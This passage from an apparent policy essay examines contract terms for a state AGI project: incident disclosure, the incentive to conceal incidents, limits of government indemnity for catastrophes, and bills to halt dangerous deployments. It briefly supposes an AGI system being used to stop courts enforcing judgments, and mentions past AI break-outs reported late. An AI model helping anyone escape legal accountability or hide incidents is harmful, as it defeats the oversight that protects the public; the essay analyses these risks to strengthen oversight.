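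A disclosure term would require the operator to report incidents quickly. California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, but the federal government has not settled what it requires. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A month later, according to IBTimes UK, the administration had still not announced a mandatory reporting requirement. CNA notes that companies often disclosed earlier break-outs weeks or months late.

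An indemnity might make operators more willing to report incidents, because they have less to fear from admitting a mistake if the state pays the damages. But the threat of losing fees discourages reporting. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the operator $20 million in fees, and the state has a 30% chance of discovering a hidden incident. The operator would then expect to gain by hiding it unless the penalty for concealment were more than about $67 million. The contract should therefore penalize concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, or impose no penalty for incidents that the operator reports promptly.

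Incident reports that go only to the agency in charge of the project do little to hold that agency to account. Its officials may want to keep an incident quiet as much as the operator does. The contract could require that a copy also go to an independent inspector or a legislative committee, and that the report be published once its contents no longer need to be secret.

None of the terms in the table makes the start-up safer. The state would need to regulate it directly, require it to buy insurance from a company that could judge its precautions, or hire a different operator.

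### Harms that would ruin the state

An indemnity is worth only what the state that gives it can pay. The US federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year in revenue, so compensating victims for a $10 trillion catastrophe would take about two years of revenue. It could borrow some of the money, but if the catastrophe had destroyed much of the economy, the government would have less to tax, and lenders would doubt that it could repay them. If nearly everyone were a victim, the government would have to tax the same people it was compensating.

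In the worst cases, no state would survive to enforce a judgment or honor an indemnity. Liability therefore gives the operator no reason to prevent the harm, so an indemnity removes no incentive. The operator's owners and staff would lose their own lives or fortunes, and no indemnity could protect them from that. Pringle recounts that Bessent, explaining his refusal of a shield, imagined a laboratory that saw a 10% chance of an extinction-level event. A shield would not change that laboratory's reasons to avoid extinction. Bessent's refusal matters for lesser catastrophes, which the same shield would cover and after which victims could still collect.

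A state can also lose its authority without losing any property. An AGI operator, or the officials who direct it, might use the system to prevent courts from enforcing judgments against them. Liability would then not deter them, and they would not need an indemnity.

For harms like these, the state has to act before the accident. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. Anthropic's own draft bill would allow a suspension only if a federal judge in Washington ordered it at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would need to find an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Such a power would be hardest to use against the government's own project, because one part of the government would have to ask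 a court to stop another.
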